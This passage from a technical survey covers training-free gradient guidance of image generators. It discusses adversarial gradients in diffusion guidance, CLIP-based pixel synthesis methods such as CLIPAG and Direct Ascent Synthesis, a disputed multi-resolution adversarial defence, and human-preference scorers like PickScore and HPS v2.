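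$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

With an exact network, the predicted clean image is the average of all the clean images that could have become $x_t$, weighted by how likely each one is given $x_t$. This prediction is blurry early in sampling and almost matches the finished picture near the end.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, describe the basic method, in which one step goes as follows:

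1. The diffusion network predicts the noise in $x_t$, and the sampler takes its ordinary step to $x_{t-1}$.
2. The formula above turns the same prediction into $\hat x_0$.
3. The scorer takes $\hat x_0$ and computes a loss $\ell$. This could be the negative log-probability of the wanted class, or the distance between a sketch of the picture and the sketch the user supplied.
4. Backpropagation carries the gradient back through the scorer and then through the diffusion network to $x_t$.
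5. The program subtracts $\eta$ times this gradient from $x_{t-1}$, where $\eta$ is the guidance scale.

Universal Guidance (Bansal et al., 2023) is an early example. It takes several gradient steps at each noise level. It also repeats each sampling step by adding fresh noise to $x_{t-1}$ to return it to level $t$, then taking the step again.

Exact guidance would average the classifier's probability over all the clean images that $x_t$ could become, whereas this method classifies a single estimate, which is the average of those images. Suppose $x_t$ could become a cat facing left or a cat facing right, and the classifier would give either one a probability of 0.9. The correct average is 0.9, but the estimate is a blend of the two cats, which the classifier may not recognise. Shen and colleagues cite a proof by other researchers that the method doesn't approximate exact guidance.

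Sending the gradient back through the diffusion network gives some protection against faint patterns. With an exact network,

$$\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell(\hat x_0) = \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\mathrm{Cov}(x_0 \mid x_t)\;\nabla_{\hat x_0}\,\ell$$

The covariance describes how the possible clean images vary, so multiplying by it shrinks the scorer's gradient in directions where they vary little. Suppose the strength of a faint pattern varies between photographs as a bell curve with standard deviation 0.01. Only about 0.03 per cent of the gradient along that pattern remains when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, but about half remains when the noise has fallen to 0.01. Faint patterns should therefore enter the picture mainly in the last steps.

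### Low loss and no bird

Shen and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on clean images to guide an ImageNet diffusion model towards the class "indigo bird", and plotted the loss at every step. The loss fluctuated at first and then fell quickly. In one run, the loss ended about as low as that of 100 real photographs of the class, but the generated picture contained no indigo bird.

They also prove that if the scorer and the diffusion model are smooth enough, each gradient step lowers the loss by at least a fixed proportion, and the loss keeps falling as long as the sampler's own moves don't undo the reduction. The proof covers only the loss, so it also applies to the run without a bird.

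They blame what they call misaligned gradients, which lower the loss without moving the image in the intended direction. (An earlier version of the paper called them adversarial gradients.) They argue that training on noisy images makes a network less prone to them, because noise smooths the loss. Take any loss between 0 and $C$ and average it over random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. However steep the original was, the average can change by at most

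$$\frac{C}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

per unit of distance in image space. An ordinary classifier has no such limit.

This explains the direction of the effect well, but the limit is too loose to rule out faint patterns. Changing every value of a 256 × 256 colour image by the smallest storable step, 2/255, moves the image a distance of about 3.5. Even with $\sigma = 1$, the formula allows the loss to change by $2.8\,C$ over that distance, which is more than the loss's whole range. Also, a network trained on noisy images isn't exactly the noise-average of a network trained on clean ones.

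Shen and colleagues' pictures are more persuasive. They started from a random background and followed each classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps, without a diffusion model. The noise-aware classifier produced images resembling a cockerel or a goldfinch, but the ordinary ResNet-50 did not. Kawar and colleagues got worse results from a noise-aware classifier, which covered photographs with noise-like patterns. The noise level may explain the difference, because Kawar and colleagues ran their classifier at its cleanest setting, while Shen and colleagues started at the noisiest and worked down.

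### Averaging over ten altered copies

By the smoothing argument, adding noise to the clean-image estimate many times and averaging the gradients should help without any training. Shen and colleagues say this would take too many noisy copies to be practical, because an image has so many dimensions in which noise can vary. Instead, they alter the estimate in the same ways as FuseDream and average the gradients over ten copies by default. With ten copies, the ordinary ResNet-50's gradient began to show the colour and shape of the target bird.

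They then measured the effect with a held-out scorer, a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples. These are average losses over 1,000 images:

| Images | Loss on the ordinary ResNet-50 | Loss on the robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Guided by the ordinary ResNet-50 | 5.91 | 6.17 |
| The same, with augmentation averaging | 5.91 | 5.98 |
| Guided by the robust ResNet-50 | 5.93 | 5.93 |
| Real photographs | 5.91 | 5.93 |

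The ordinary network's loss was the same for guided images as for photographs, with or without averaging. The robust network's loss was higher for guided images than for photographs, by 0.24 without averaging and by 0.05 with it.

These losses are strangely high. A confident correct answer normally has a cross-entropy near 0, and guessing evenly among 1,000 classes gives 6.91. The losses would make sense if the program had converted the network's outputs to probabilities twice, because complete certainty in the correct class would then give a loss of $\ln(e + 999) - 1 \approx 5.91$. If so, the robust network gave the wanted class an average probability of about 0.74 with plain guidance, 0.93 with averaging and 0.98 for photographs. Both networks would then have assigned most of the images to the wanted class even without averaging, and the missing indigo bird would be among the minority of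 failures.

This is the clearest measurement so far of how averaging affects adversarial images, because it compares the same guidance with and without averaging and scores the results with a held-out robust classifier that is unlikely to respond to faint patterns. But that classifier can still be wrong about images with the right texture or background, and the study didn't ask people what the images showed.

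The averaging raised the time per step only slightly, from 0.541 to 0.571 seconds, because the scorer, here a CLIP model, is much smaller than the diffusion network.

The comparisons with other methods are less informative, because Shen and colleagues' full method also adapts the size of each guidance step. When a CLIP model guided an ImageNet diffusion model from text, the full method reached a CLIP score of 27.7, compared with 25.9 for FreeDoM, the best competitor, and 25.7 for Universal Guidance. Shen and colleagues computed these scores with a larger CLIP model to avoid rewarding adversarial images, but GLIDE's human comparison showed that a second CLIP model gives little protection.

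Shen and colleagues concede that misaligned gradients can't be fully eliminated without training.

### Steadying the gradient from step to step

Vaeth and colleagues found that their clean-trained classifier did no better than guessing on noisy photographs of faces, but its accuracy was high again when it received the clean-image estimate instead. Using the estimate also made its gradient change much less between neighbouring noise levels, though still more than a noise-aware classifier's did.

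To steady it further, they replaced the gradient $g$ at each step with a moving average $\nu$:

$$\nu \leftarrow \beta\,\nu + (1-\beta)\,g$$

With $\beta = 0.99$, each new gradient contributes 1 per cent of the average, and its influence halves every 69 steps. If the misleading part of the gradient were independent from step to step, averaging would shrink it by a factor of about 14 and leave the part shared across steps unchanged. This works like averaging over crops and has the same limit, but it averages over successive sampling steps instead of simultaneous views.

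The gradient average starts at zero, and Vaeth and colleagues deliberately leave this uncorrected because gradients from the noisiest images are unreliable. If the gradient were constant, the average would reach only 63 per cent of its strength after the first 100 of their 400 steps.

By their measure, the averaged gradient matched the noise-aware classifier's gradient in stability, especially at lower noise levels. Some of this stability follows directly from the averaging, since each step moves the average only a hundredth of the way toward the new gradient. They also tried the update rule from Adam, a common training algorithm, which both averages and rescales the gradient. This made the gradient less stable at high noise levels.

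The generated images are better evidence. Vaeth and colleagues measured the percentage of them that the guiding classifier assigned to the wanted class, the FID against all real images, and a class-specific FID against real images of the wanted class only. The guiding classifier's assignments are weak evidence, but neither FID uses them. Guidance failed completely when the classifier was given the noisy image itself, because the gradient pushed the sampler so far off course that it couldn't recover. With the clean-image estimate and a high enough guidance scale, every version produced images that the classifier assigned to the wanted class. The moving average with $\beta = 0.99$ gave the best class-specific FID.

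They tested it on three datasets:

- **SportBalls** consists of 64 × 64 images of one of three kinds of ball on a white background, and the aim was to generate baseballs. Guidance raised the classifier's accuracy from 29.6 to 91.1 per cent and cut the class-specific FID from 155.2 to 18.5. The overall FID rose from 54.4 to 69.6, as it should when two of the three balls disappear.
- **CelebA** consists of photographs of faces, again at 64 × 64 pixels, and the target was the label "female". The class-specific FID reached 13.9, better than guidance by the noise-aware classifier.
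- **CelebA-HQ** has larger faces, at 256 × 256 pixels, and here the diffusion model came from other researchers. The classifier accepted over 99 per cent of the images, and the class-specific FID fell by 7.5 while the overall FID rose by 5.1.

The SportBalls result is strong evidence that guidance changed what the pictures showed. If it had only added faint patterns to footballs so that the classifier labeled them baseballs, the class-specific FID should have stayed near 155. But telling three balls apart on a white background is a very easy classification task, so the result may not extend to harder ones.

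The CelebA-HQ result is harder to interpret. About 64 per cent of the photographs are already labelled "female", so the class-specific FID had little room to fall. Vaeth and colleagues report that guidance altered male faces slightly "towards what the classifier believes are female features". A slight alteration that takes the classifier to over 99 per cent could be partly adversarial. Testing the images with a held-out classifier would have helped to check this.

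### Predicting noise, velocity or the clean image

The clean-image estimate is only as good as the diffusion network behind it. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, argue that it matters what the network has learned to predict. In their notation, which runs the other way from the one above, a noisy image is

$$z_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\epsilon$$

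so $t = 0$ is pure noise and $t = 1$ is the clean image $x$. A network can predict the noise $\epsilon$, the velocity $v = x - \epsilon$, or the clean image itself. Converting the first two into a clean-image estimate also converts their errors:

| Network's output | Clean-image estimate | Error in the estimate | Factor at $t = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | $(z_t - (1-t)\,\epsilon_\theta)/t$ | $\frac{1-t}{t}$ times the network's error | 99 |
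| Velocity | $z_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta$ | $(1-t)$ times the network's error | 0.99 |
| Clean image | $x_\theta$ | the network's error | 1 |

If the scorer's loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the lengths of the three guidance gradients are at most

$$\frac{L}{t}\left(1 + (1-t)\|J_\epsilon\|\right), \qquad L\left(1 + (1-t)\|J_v\|\right), \qquad L\,\|J_x\|$$

where $\|J\|$ measures how strongly the network's output responds to its input. If all three responses equal 1, the limits at $t = 0.01$ are $199L$, $1.99L$ and $L$.

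These bounds exaggerate the difference. With exact networks, all three methods would give the same estimate and gradient, because each output can be computed from the others. The formula for noise prediction subtracts two nearly equal terms before dividing by $t$, but the bound adds their sizes. So noise prediction is more fragile only to the extent that the network's errors keep the terms from cancelling. That could still matter a lot in the early steps, when small errors grow the most.

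Lee and Lee first tested this on points along two crossed lines, embedded in spaces of up to 512 dimensions. They trained small networks that differed only in what they predicted, and guided them all at the same strength. In 512 dimensions, 93.3 per cent of the samples from clean-image prediction stayed close to the lines, compared with 21.5 per cent for velocity prediction and 0.5 per cent for noise prediction. The comparison is well controlled, but real images are much more complex than two lines.

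Lee and Lee then used classifier-free guidance to steer each model towards one of 30 ImageNet bird classes, and an existing species classifier to steer it towards one of 143 species within those classes. They evaluated the results with a separate classifier. They also measured Child FID, their name for the FID between the guided images and a dataset of real bird photographs. They regard high classifier accuracy with a poor Child FID as adversarial success, in which images fool the classifier without resembling real members of the class.

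Few earlier studies could have detected this. Lee and Lee surveyed 17 papers on guidance methods and found that only two reported measures that could detect images drifting away from realistic ones (precision and recall). FreeDoM scored its images with the same networks it had used to guide their generation.

At a matching accuracy of about 26.6 per cent, the models had different Child FIDs:

| Model | Network's output | Child FID at 26.6% accuracy | Child FID with strong guidance |
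|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | Noise | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| SiT | Velocity | 34.7 | not given |
| PixelFlow | Velocity | not given | 47.7 |
| JiT-H | Clean image | 32.9 | 30.6 |

The most controlled comparison is between DiT and SiT, which share an architecture, training data and compressed image space. SiT, which predicts velocity, did 3.4 points better than DiT, which predicts noise. JiT-H did better still, but it is larger and works directly on pixels.

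The theory predicts that noise prediction should become adversarial at the lowest guidance strength, but the Child FID doesn't quite show this. As guidance grew, the score that clearly got worse was that of PixelFlow, which predicts velocity. It improved from 44.1 to 36.2 and then rose to 47.7. The Child FID of DiT, which predicts noise, stagnated while its accuracy rose to 29.6 per cent. DiT's FID against ImageNet as a whole rose from 6.7 to 14.2, and many of its birds had similar poses and dark backgrounds. Strong guidance often reduces variety in this way, and people could presumably still see birds, so this isn't good evidence of adversarial images in the sense used here.

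The test is less sensitive than it looks, for two reasons. Child FID pools all the species, so it can show that a set of images resembles bird photographs, but not that each image shows the right bird. For JiT-H, stronger guidance improved Child FID from 32.9 to 30.6 even though accuracy fell from 26.6 to 26.0 per cent. Accuracy is also low compared with the $30/143 \approx 21$ per cent expected from choosing a species at random within the correct ImageNet class, so the species classifier may have had little influence on any of the models.

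In a style-transfer test, Lee and Lee used a CLIP model to push ImageNet pictures towards the style of a painting, and a separate classifier checked whether the original subject was still recognisable. With stronger guidance, DiT matched the style better, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 89 to 1.5 per cent. JiT-H matched the style slightly better than DiT, and the classifier was still 49.5 per cent accurate on its images. The guidance loss measured only how well texture statistics matched, so DiT satisfied it without preserving the subject.

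### Guiding with the classifier under study

Research on natural adversarial examples deliberately uses the same mechanism, guiding a diffusion model with a classifier's gradient to make realistic images that the classifier gets wrong. Visual counterfactual explanation has nearly the opposite aim, which is to find a small, realistic edit to a picture that changes the classifier's answer and so shows people what the answer depends on. An invisible perturbation would change the answer without showing this, and training the classifier to resist such perturbations would produce a different classifier from the one being explained.

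In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) run Stable Diffusion to the end and score the finished picture instead of a clean-image estimate. They then send the gradient back through every sampling step to the starting noise and the text conditioning. To make adversarial changes less likely, they average the loss over random crops of the picture, with noise added to each crop. They found that this gave more meaningful changes, and their example gradients are more concentrated on the object of interest.

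In a user study, people preferred the newer method's explanations 59.5 per cent of the time and those of an earlier method, which relied on a robust classifier, 18.1 per cent of the time. They rated the rest as equal. The two methods differ in many ways, so the result is only weak evidence that the averaging helps.

Visible misleading features survived the crops, as expected. In one example, the program started from a picture of a fireboat and strengthened a feature the classifier associates with great white sharks. This changed the surface of the water but left the boat in place, and the classifier labeled the image "great white shark" although nothing in it looked like one. This adversarial image is also useful because it shows that the classifier relies on the water.

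*DocVCE* (Saifullah, Agne and colleagues, 2025) explains classifiers of scanned documents, for example by turning a letter into a memo. It uses the clean-image estimate, but in early experiments plain classifier guidance still generally produced adversarial examples. To address this, it uses gradient consensus filtering, taken from an earlier method called LDCE. At each step, the filter computes two gradients for the wanted class, one from the classifier under study and one from the diffusion model's implicit classifier. It sets the first gradient to zero in each patch where the angle between the two exceeds 45 degrees.

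In practice each patch is a single position in a compressed image of 64 × 64 positions, each holding three numbers. A random direction in three dimensions has about a 15 per cent chance of lying within 45 degrees of a given direction. If the two gradients were unrelated, the filter would remove about 85 per cent of the classifier's gradient, but the remainder could still contain a weakened adversarial pattern.

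The filter removes the parts of the gradient that the generative model doesn't associate with the class. It could therefore remove a texture that fools the classifier in every crop, which averaging over crops would not. However, it needs a diffusion model trained on the classifier's own labels, so it loses the main advantage of training-free guidance. It may also hide flaws in the classifier that the explanation should reveal. If a document classifier relied on a quirk that the diffusion model hadn't linked to memos, the filter would remove that part of the gradient, and the explanation would make the classifier look more sensible than it is.

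Neither remedy has a published measurement as direct as Shen and colleagues' comparison with a robust network. Saifullah and colleagues compared their method with LDCE, but both use the filter. The main difference is that only Saifullah and colleagues' sampler adds fresh noise at every step. On two of the three datasets, fresh noise made the documents more realistic. On a collection of tobacco-industry documents, for instance, their method had an FID of 23.9 with one classifier, compared with 44.8 for LDCE (lower is better). On the largest dataset, LDCE was slightly better. Saifullah and colleagues suggest that randomness may help the sampler recover after each noisy push from the classifier.

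They then restore parts of the original document wherever this doesn't change the classifier's answer or lower its confidence much. In one example, the program had altered a letter's title, header and signature, and the restoration showed that changing the header alone was enough for the classifier to label it a memo. Restoring parts of the original makes the explanation much easier to read. It also cuts the FID sharply, from 9.8 to 2.5 in one case, but mostly because large parts of the document are the original again.

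## Drawing pixels from CLIP without a generator

Most of the programs described so far paired the scorer with a generator, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to a good picture. If a program changes the pixels directly, anything recognisable in the result must come from the scorer's gradient and the way the program represents the image. With CLIP, the plain version of this method produces noise. Researchers have improved the results by retraining CLIP to give a better gradient and by representing the image so that fine patterns build up slowly.

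### Perturbations that carry over to new words

In January 2021, about a week after OpenAI released CLIP, Stanislav Fort tried to fool it with small pixel changes. In *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, Fort used CLIP to classify CIFAR-10 pictures by comparing each one with the ten class names, and it got 87.37 per cent of the test pictures right. Changing a picture's pixels along the gradient towards a wrong class typically raised CLIP's confidence in that class above 90 per cent in fewer than 100 steps, and the picture looked almost the same.

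Fort then replaced the class names with synonyms, and CLIP labelled an aeroplane altered towards "frog" as a "toad". It matched another aeroplane, altered towards "deer", with "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", although perturbations carried over to such vague descriptions much less often. He concluded that the altered image "actually looks like the adversarial class to the model" and that the effect does not depend on a quirk of one label.

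He is right that the effect isn't tied to one label, but this may be due mostly to the text encoder. CLIP chooses between "aeroplane" and "frog" by comparing the image embedding $v$ with the difference between the two text embeddings, $d = t_{\text{frog}} - t_{\text{aeroplane}}$. Let $d'$ be the same difference for the reworded labels. If a perturbation moves $v$ a distance $a$ along $d$, the reworded comparison changes by

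$$a\,\|d'\| \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $d$ and $d'$. Synonyms have similar embeddings, so $\theta$ is small and the reworded answer changes too, whatever pixel pattern moved $v$. To find out whether the pattern is real evidence of frogs, one would have to test it on a network with different weights. Fort tested one model and gave examples instead of success rates.

Fort's next experiment, in *Pixels still beat text*, suggests that the patterns depend on the particular image. He pasted stickers with handwritten class names onto the pictures. When the names were correct, CLIP classified all 10,000 test pictures correctly, but tiny pixel changes could still easily fool it. Changes confined to the sticker often failed, perhaps because it was small. Fort also pasted stickers altered in this way onto other pictures. They slightly raised the probability of the class he was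 targeting, but CLIP still classified the new pictures correctly. An adversarial bug would behave this way, though Fort tried this on only a few pictures.

### Fine-tuning CLIP on adversarial examples

Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, applied adversarial training to CLIP. For each captioned image, the training program finds the small perturbation $\delta$ that most reduces the image's similarity to its caption. It then adjusts the image encoder's weights $\theta$ to restore that similarity:

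$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,T)} \max_{\|\delta\| \leq 1.5} \left[1 - \cos\left(f_{\text{image}}(x+\delta),\, f_{\text{text}}(T)\right)\right]$$

A perturbation of length 1.5, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, changes each value by about 0.004, the smallest step in an 8-bit file. Ganz and Elad kept the limit this low because training with larger perturbations might have made CLIP lose much of what it had learned. They left the text encoder unchanged, so training took less compute and was more stable.

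They compared gradients for several pictures and captions. Ordinary CLIP's gradient showed only a meaningless blocky pattern, caused by the square patches its transformer divides an image into. Averaging over random noise removed the blocks and helped somewhat, but adversarial fine-tuning helped more.

Their most informative test used CLIPDraw, which draws with curves and needs no generator. They made drawings for 100 prompts with ordinary CLIP and with the fine-tuned model, CLIPAG, each with and without augmented copies of the drawing. Two other CLIP models then matched each drawing to one of the 100 prompts. Random guessing would be right 1 per cent of the time.

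| Steering model | Augmented copies | Prompts identified by a ConvNext CLIP (%) | Prompts identified by a ViT-H/14 CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | No | 2 | 1 |
| CLIPAG | No | 19 | 32 |
| Ordinary CLIP | Yes | 31 | 70 |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 52 | 72 |

In the first row, the held-out models did no better than chance on the drawings that Frans and colleagues had called nonsense, so whatever raised the steering model's score was mostly specific to that model. A second CLIP model can evidently detect failures this severe, even though one gave misleading results in GLIDE's comparison of guidance methods.

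Augmentation averaging alone also did better than adversarial fine-tuning alone. Combining the two worked best when measured with the ConvNext model, but the other model's scores showed no real difference from averaging alone (70 and 72 per cent, with only 100 drawings).

To make pictures from pixels, CLIPAG works as follows:

1. The program draws many random 16 × 16 images from a simple statistical model of small photographs. They contain little more than coloured blobs.
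2. It enlarges them to 224 × 224 pixels and keeps the one that CLIP rates closest to the prompt.
3. It makes several copies of this image and randomly crops and alters each one.
4. CLIPAG scores the copies, and the program uses the gradient to change the pixels of the original.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 1,000 times.

The pictures generally show what the prompt describes, often in the style of a colourful cartoon. For 100 COCO captions, their average similarity score from a held-out CLIP model was 36.8, compared with 33.4 for VQGAN+CLIP and 34.3 for VQGAN with CLIPAG. The higher score without a generator doesn't prove the pictures were better, because a search with more freedom can also exploit the scorer more.

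CLIPAG did less well on FID. Over 30,000 captions, it scored 42.3, compared with 27.5 for DALL-E and 12.2 for GLIDE. Its Inception score was slightly higher than DALL-E's (18.7 compared with 17.9). Ganz and Elad suspect that the colourful, artistic style of its images worsened the FID, since COCO consists of photographs. They did not ask people to judge the images.

Like CLIPDraw's drawings, some of the pictures contained attempts to write words from the prompt, such as "fiesta" and "tower". Adversarial training probably can't prevent this, because a small perturbation doesn't make a written word illegible.

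In *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, Ganz and Elad (2024) acknowledged that CLIPAG's images are often unrealistic and that the method relies heavily on augmented copies. Their new method, CLIP-JEM, also generates images during training by following the model's gradient, then adds them to the training batch as wrong matches for their captions. The image encoder learns to give these images low similarity to the captions, much as a GAN's discriminator learns to reject generated images.

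They report that this improves FID by more than 20 points without any augmentation. Architecture still matters a great deal. Of two CLIP-JEM models with 88 million parameters each, the vision transformer's images had the higher CLIP similarity (34.5 compared with 31.6) but about twice the FID (68.3 compared with 34.8).

### Writing the image as a sum of resolutions

The other approach leaves CLIP unchanged and changes what the optimiser adjusts. *Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints* (2026) describes Deep Daze, for example, which stores the picture in a small network and updates its weights instead of the pixels. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) still optimises the pixels directly, but uses random augmentations and penalty terms.

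Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, write the image as a sum of components at different resolutions:

$$x = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\left(\sum_{r} \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\right)$$

Each $P_r$ is an $r \times r$ colour image, for $r$ from 1 to 224, and the program enlarges them all to full size before adding them. The tanh function keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. At every step, the program makes 32 copies of the picture, shifts each by up to 56 pixels in either direction and adds noise. It averages the gradients from three CLIP models and updates every $P_r$ together. A picture takes 100 steps, or a few seconds on one graphics card.

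To see why this favours broad shapes, ignore the tanh and write the enlargement of $P_r$ as a matrix $U_r$. If $g$ is the gradient for the pixels, the gradient for $P_r$ is $U_r^\top g$. With step size $\eta$, one update of all the components changes the picture by

$$\Delta x = \eta \sum_r U_r U_r^\top g$$

One value in $P_r$ controls a block of about $(224/r)^2$ pixels. If the gradient pushes all of them the same way, their pushes add up, and the component amplifies the change by $(224/r)^2$. If the gradient alternates within the block, the pushes cancel. A pattern with $f$ light-and-dark cycles across the picture needs a grid of at least $2f$ values per side, so only the finer components contribute to it. The total amplification is roughly

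$$G(f) \approx \sum_{r=2f}^{224} \left(\frac{224}{r}\right)^2$$

This is about 6,500 for a pattern with 4 cycles and about 90 for one with 80 cycles, so the broad pattern grows about 70 times faster when the gradient is equally strong for both. If the program changed pixels directly, both would grow at the same rate.

The sum doesn't rule out any image, because the full-resolution component alone can produce any pattern. The highest-scoring images are therefore the same as before, including the ones that look like noise. But fine patterns build up slowly with this method, which stops after 100 steps, and the random shifts and added noise lower the scores of many such patterns. Fort and Whitaker report that neither the augmentations nor the sum of resolutions is enough alone.

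Their evidence for this is a comparison of pictures. Optimising the pixels directly gave noise, augmentation with several CLIP models gave some structure, and adding the sum of resolutions gave a coherent image. *Ensemble everything everywhere*, an earlier paper that Fort co-wrote, shows a similar sequence for a prompt about the University of Cambridge. Noise and random shifts were enough to make the buildings in that sequence recognisable, and the sum of resolutions made the picture much clearer. Neither sequence includes a picture made with the sum of resolutions but no augmentation.

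The main measurement in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* is the power spectrum, which records how strong the patterns are at each frequency $f$. Power falls roughly as $1/f^2$ in photographs, and it did the same in the generated image. Fort and Whitaker treat this as a sign that their method produces natural images.

But this spectrum follows from the formula for $G$ even if the gradient is meaningless. Suppose the gradient is static, with equal power at every frequency. For broad patterns, $G(f)$ is roughly proportional to $1/f$, so the picture's power falls as $1/f^2$. Static would also make the values in $P_r$ shrink as $1/r$, which is about what *Ensemble everything everywhere* reports for one of its CLIP images. The spectrum therefore seems to come mostly from summing the resolutions, and a picture of random clouds could have the same spectrum.

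The pictures themselves are better evidence. They include volcanic eruptions, Cambridge on a winter night, and national flags that are recognisable despite mistakes. Fort and Whitaker also recovered the main contents and style of an existing picture from its embedding, which has only 512 numbers. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* found that matching an image's embedding gives more realistic results than matching a text's, and suggests that CLIP's text and image embeddings are somewhat separate.

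Image quality varies between runs and prompts, and some CLIP models gave particularly bad results for no obvious reason. The program also steers away from the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to keep written words out of the image, and from "multiple exposure" to prevent several images from appearing on top of one another.

Fort and Whitaker report no FID, human ratings or held-out scores. *Ensemble everything everywhere* includes a small check on eight pictures made by the same method from seven ImageNet classifiers. GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced, two general-purpose AI models, correctly named the content of all eight.

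### What CLIP's gradient contains

Direct Ascent Synthesis is better evidence about ordinary CLIP than CLIPAG is, because it leaves the network unchanged, while CLIPAG uses an image encoder that had further training, though only a short fine-tuning. Building the image as a sum of resolutions favours broad shapes but adds no information about Cambridge or the Swiss flag. That information must come from CLIP's gradient, so the gradient can produce recognisable scenes once something suppresses its other components.

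Fort and Whitaker go further and claim that networks trained only to recognise images "inherently contain powerful generative capabilities", but their results don't establish this. A good generator should produce images about as varied and ordinary as those in its training data, whereas their method searches for images with high scores. CLIPAG also searches for high-scoring images, and its FID was much worse than GLIDE's. As evidence of variety, Fort and Whitaker show four pictures for each of two prompts, which is too few to judge by.

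Nobody has compared the two remedies on the same prompts with human judges. The closest test is the comparison with 32 altered views, described earlier, which favoured robust CLIP models. The remedies should work well together, because fine-tuning reduces the misleading part of the gradient and the sum of resolutions slows the growth of any remaining fine patterns. An obvious next experiment is to run Direct Ascent Synthesis with CLIPAG and ask people what they see. Written words would probably remain a problem, since both methods produce them.

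### A disputed defence based on the same idea

*Ensemble everything everywhere* also used multiple resolutions to defend classifiers against adversarial examples. Its classifier receives four copies of each picture at different resolutions, with random shifts and noise. It also makes a prediction from each of several internal layers and combines these predictions so that no single layer dominates.

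In the paper's tests, the best version correctly classified 72 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures and 48 per cent of CIFAR-100 pictures under a standard set of attacks, without adversarial training. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The best adversarially trained models at the time scored 74 and 43 per cent.

Following the classifier's gradient from a plain grey image also produced recognisable pictures. Fort and his co-author Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model is robust if attacks on it typically produce changes that people can interpret.

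Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attribute most of the defence's apparent robustness to gradient masking. With gradient masking, the gradient near a picture doesn't point towards the closest adversarial examples, so tests that follow the gradient miss them. They found that the defence's randomness and its way of combining layers made the loss surface too jagged for standard tests to search properly.

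The first version of their evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that an error let its perturbations grow to 20 times the allowed size. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged and corrected the error. In the new version, which also includes results from a separate evaluation, accuracy fell from 62 to 11 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 48 to 14 per cent on CIFAR-100, measured on 100 test pictures from each dataset.

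Fort reported a preliminary accuracy of more than 20 per cent on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the corrected figure, because Zhang and colleagues tested the version whose code was public. Both results are far below the original 48 per cent.

Fort also argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count as failures, because they change what people see. At a lecture, he showed the audience a house altered towards "road" and a sea altered towards "mountain", with a short list of possible answers. Most people gave the same wrong answers as the model. However, he showed only two pictures, and CIFAR-100 images are so small that people can find them ambiguous even when they haven't been altered. Zhang and colleagues agree that some of the perturbations they found are interpretable, but say others don't seem to be.

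The corrected results are strong evidence against the proposed link between interpretable changes and robustness. Following this model's gradient can produce an apple that people recognise, yet small perturbations still fool the model most of the time. A scorer whose gradient produces recognisable images may therefore be unreliable for checking images optimised against it.

The failure of the defence matters less for making pictures, because a drawing program only needs its own search to end at a recognisable image, while a defence has to withstand the worst perturbation anyone can find. Zhang and colleagues say the multi-resolution approach appears useful for generating and editing images with a single CLIP model.

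## Following gradients from human-preference scorers

CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and in GLIDE's human comparison its gradient hardly improved realism. Preference scorers are meant to address this by learning from people's choices between pictures to predict which one people will prefer for a given prompt. DRaFT and ReNO both follow the gradients of such scorers, and both improve pictures. But if the optimisation goes on too long, the score can keep rising while the pictures become garish or all look alike. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking (the "reward" is the score).

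### Learning from choices between pictures

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (*Pick-a-Pic*, 2023) trained PickScore on choices that people made in a web app. A user wrote a prompt, received two generated pictures, and picked the better one or declared a tie. Wu, Hao and colleagues (*Human Preference Score v2*, 2023) hired 50 people to rank pictures for HPS v2. Xu, Liu and colleagues (*ImageReward*, 2023) collected about 137,000 comparisons from trained annotators for their scorer, also called ImageReward. PickScore and HPS v2 are fine-tuned versions of a large CLIP model, ViT-H/14. ImageReward starts from BLIP, a different network for images and text.

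All three learn from pairs of pictures $x_1$ and $x_2$ made for the same prompt $T$. The scorer's predicted probability that people prefer the first is

$$P(x_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{s(T, x_1)}}{e^{s(T, x_1)} + e^{s(T, x_2)}}$$

so a lead of one point means 73 per cent. Training adjusts the weights to make the picture people chose more probable. For PickScore and HPS v2, $s$ is still CLIP's similarity, multiplied by a learned constant.

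This training makes the scorers much better at predicting choices. Wu and colleagues compared them on the HPS v2 test set:

| Predictor | Agreement with people's choices (%) |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 without preference training | 65.1 |
| ImageReward | 74.0 |
| PickScore | 79.8 |
| HPS v2 | 83.3 |
| Another person | 78.1 |

The figure for HPS v2 is slightly flattering, because Wu and colleagues chose its training settings to do well on this test set.

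A scorer that predicts people's choices well can still have an unreliable gradient, for much the same reason that an accurate classifier can be a poor guide. The loss depends only on the difference in score between two pictures in the training data, which came from ordinary generators or cameras. In the HPS v2 data, pictures from VQGAN+CLIP and FuseDream, which both follow CLIP's gradient, appear only in the test set. The scorer therefore had no training examples showing that people dislike what a gradient search produces. Faint patterns are even harder to cover, because teaching a scorer to ignore one would require pairs of pictures that differ only in the pattern, with people choosing between them at random.

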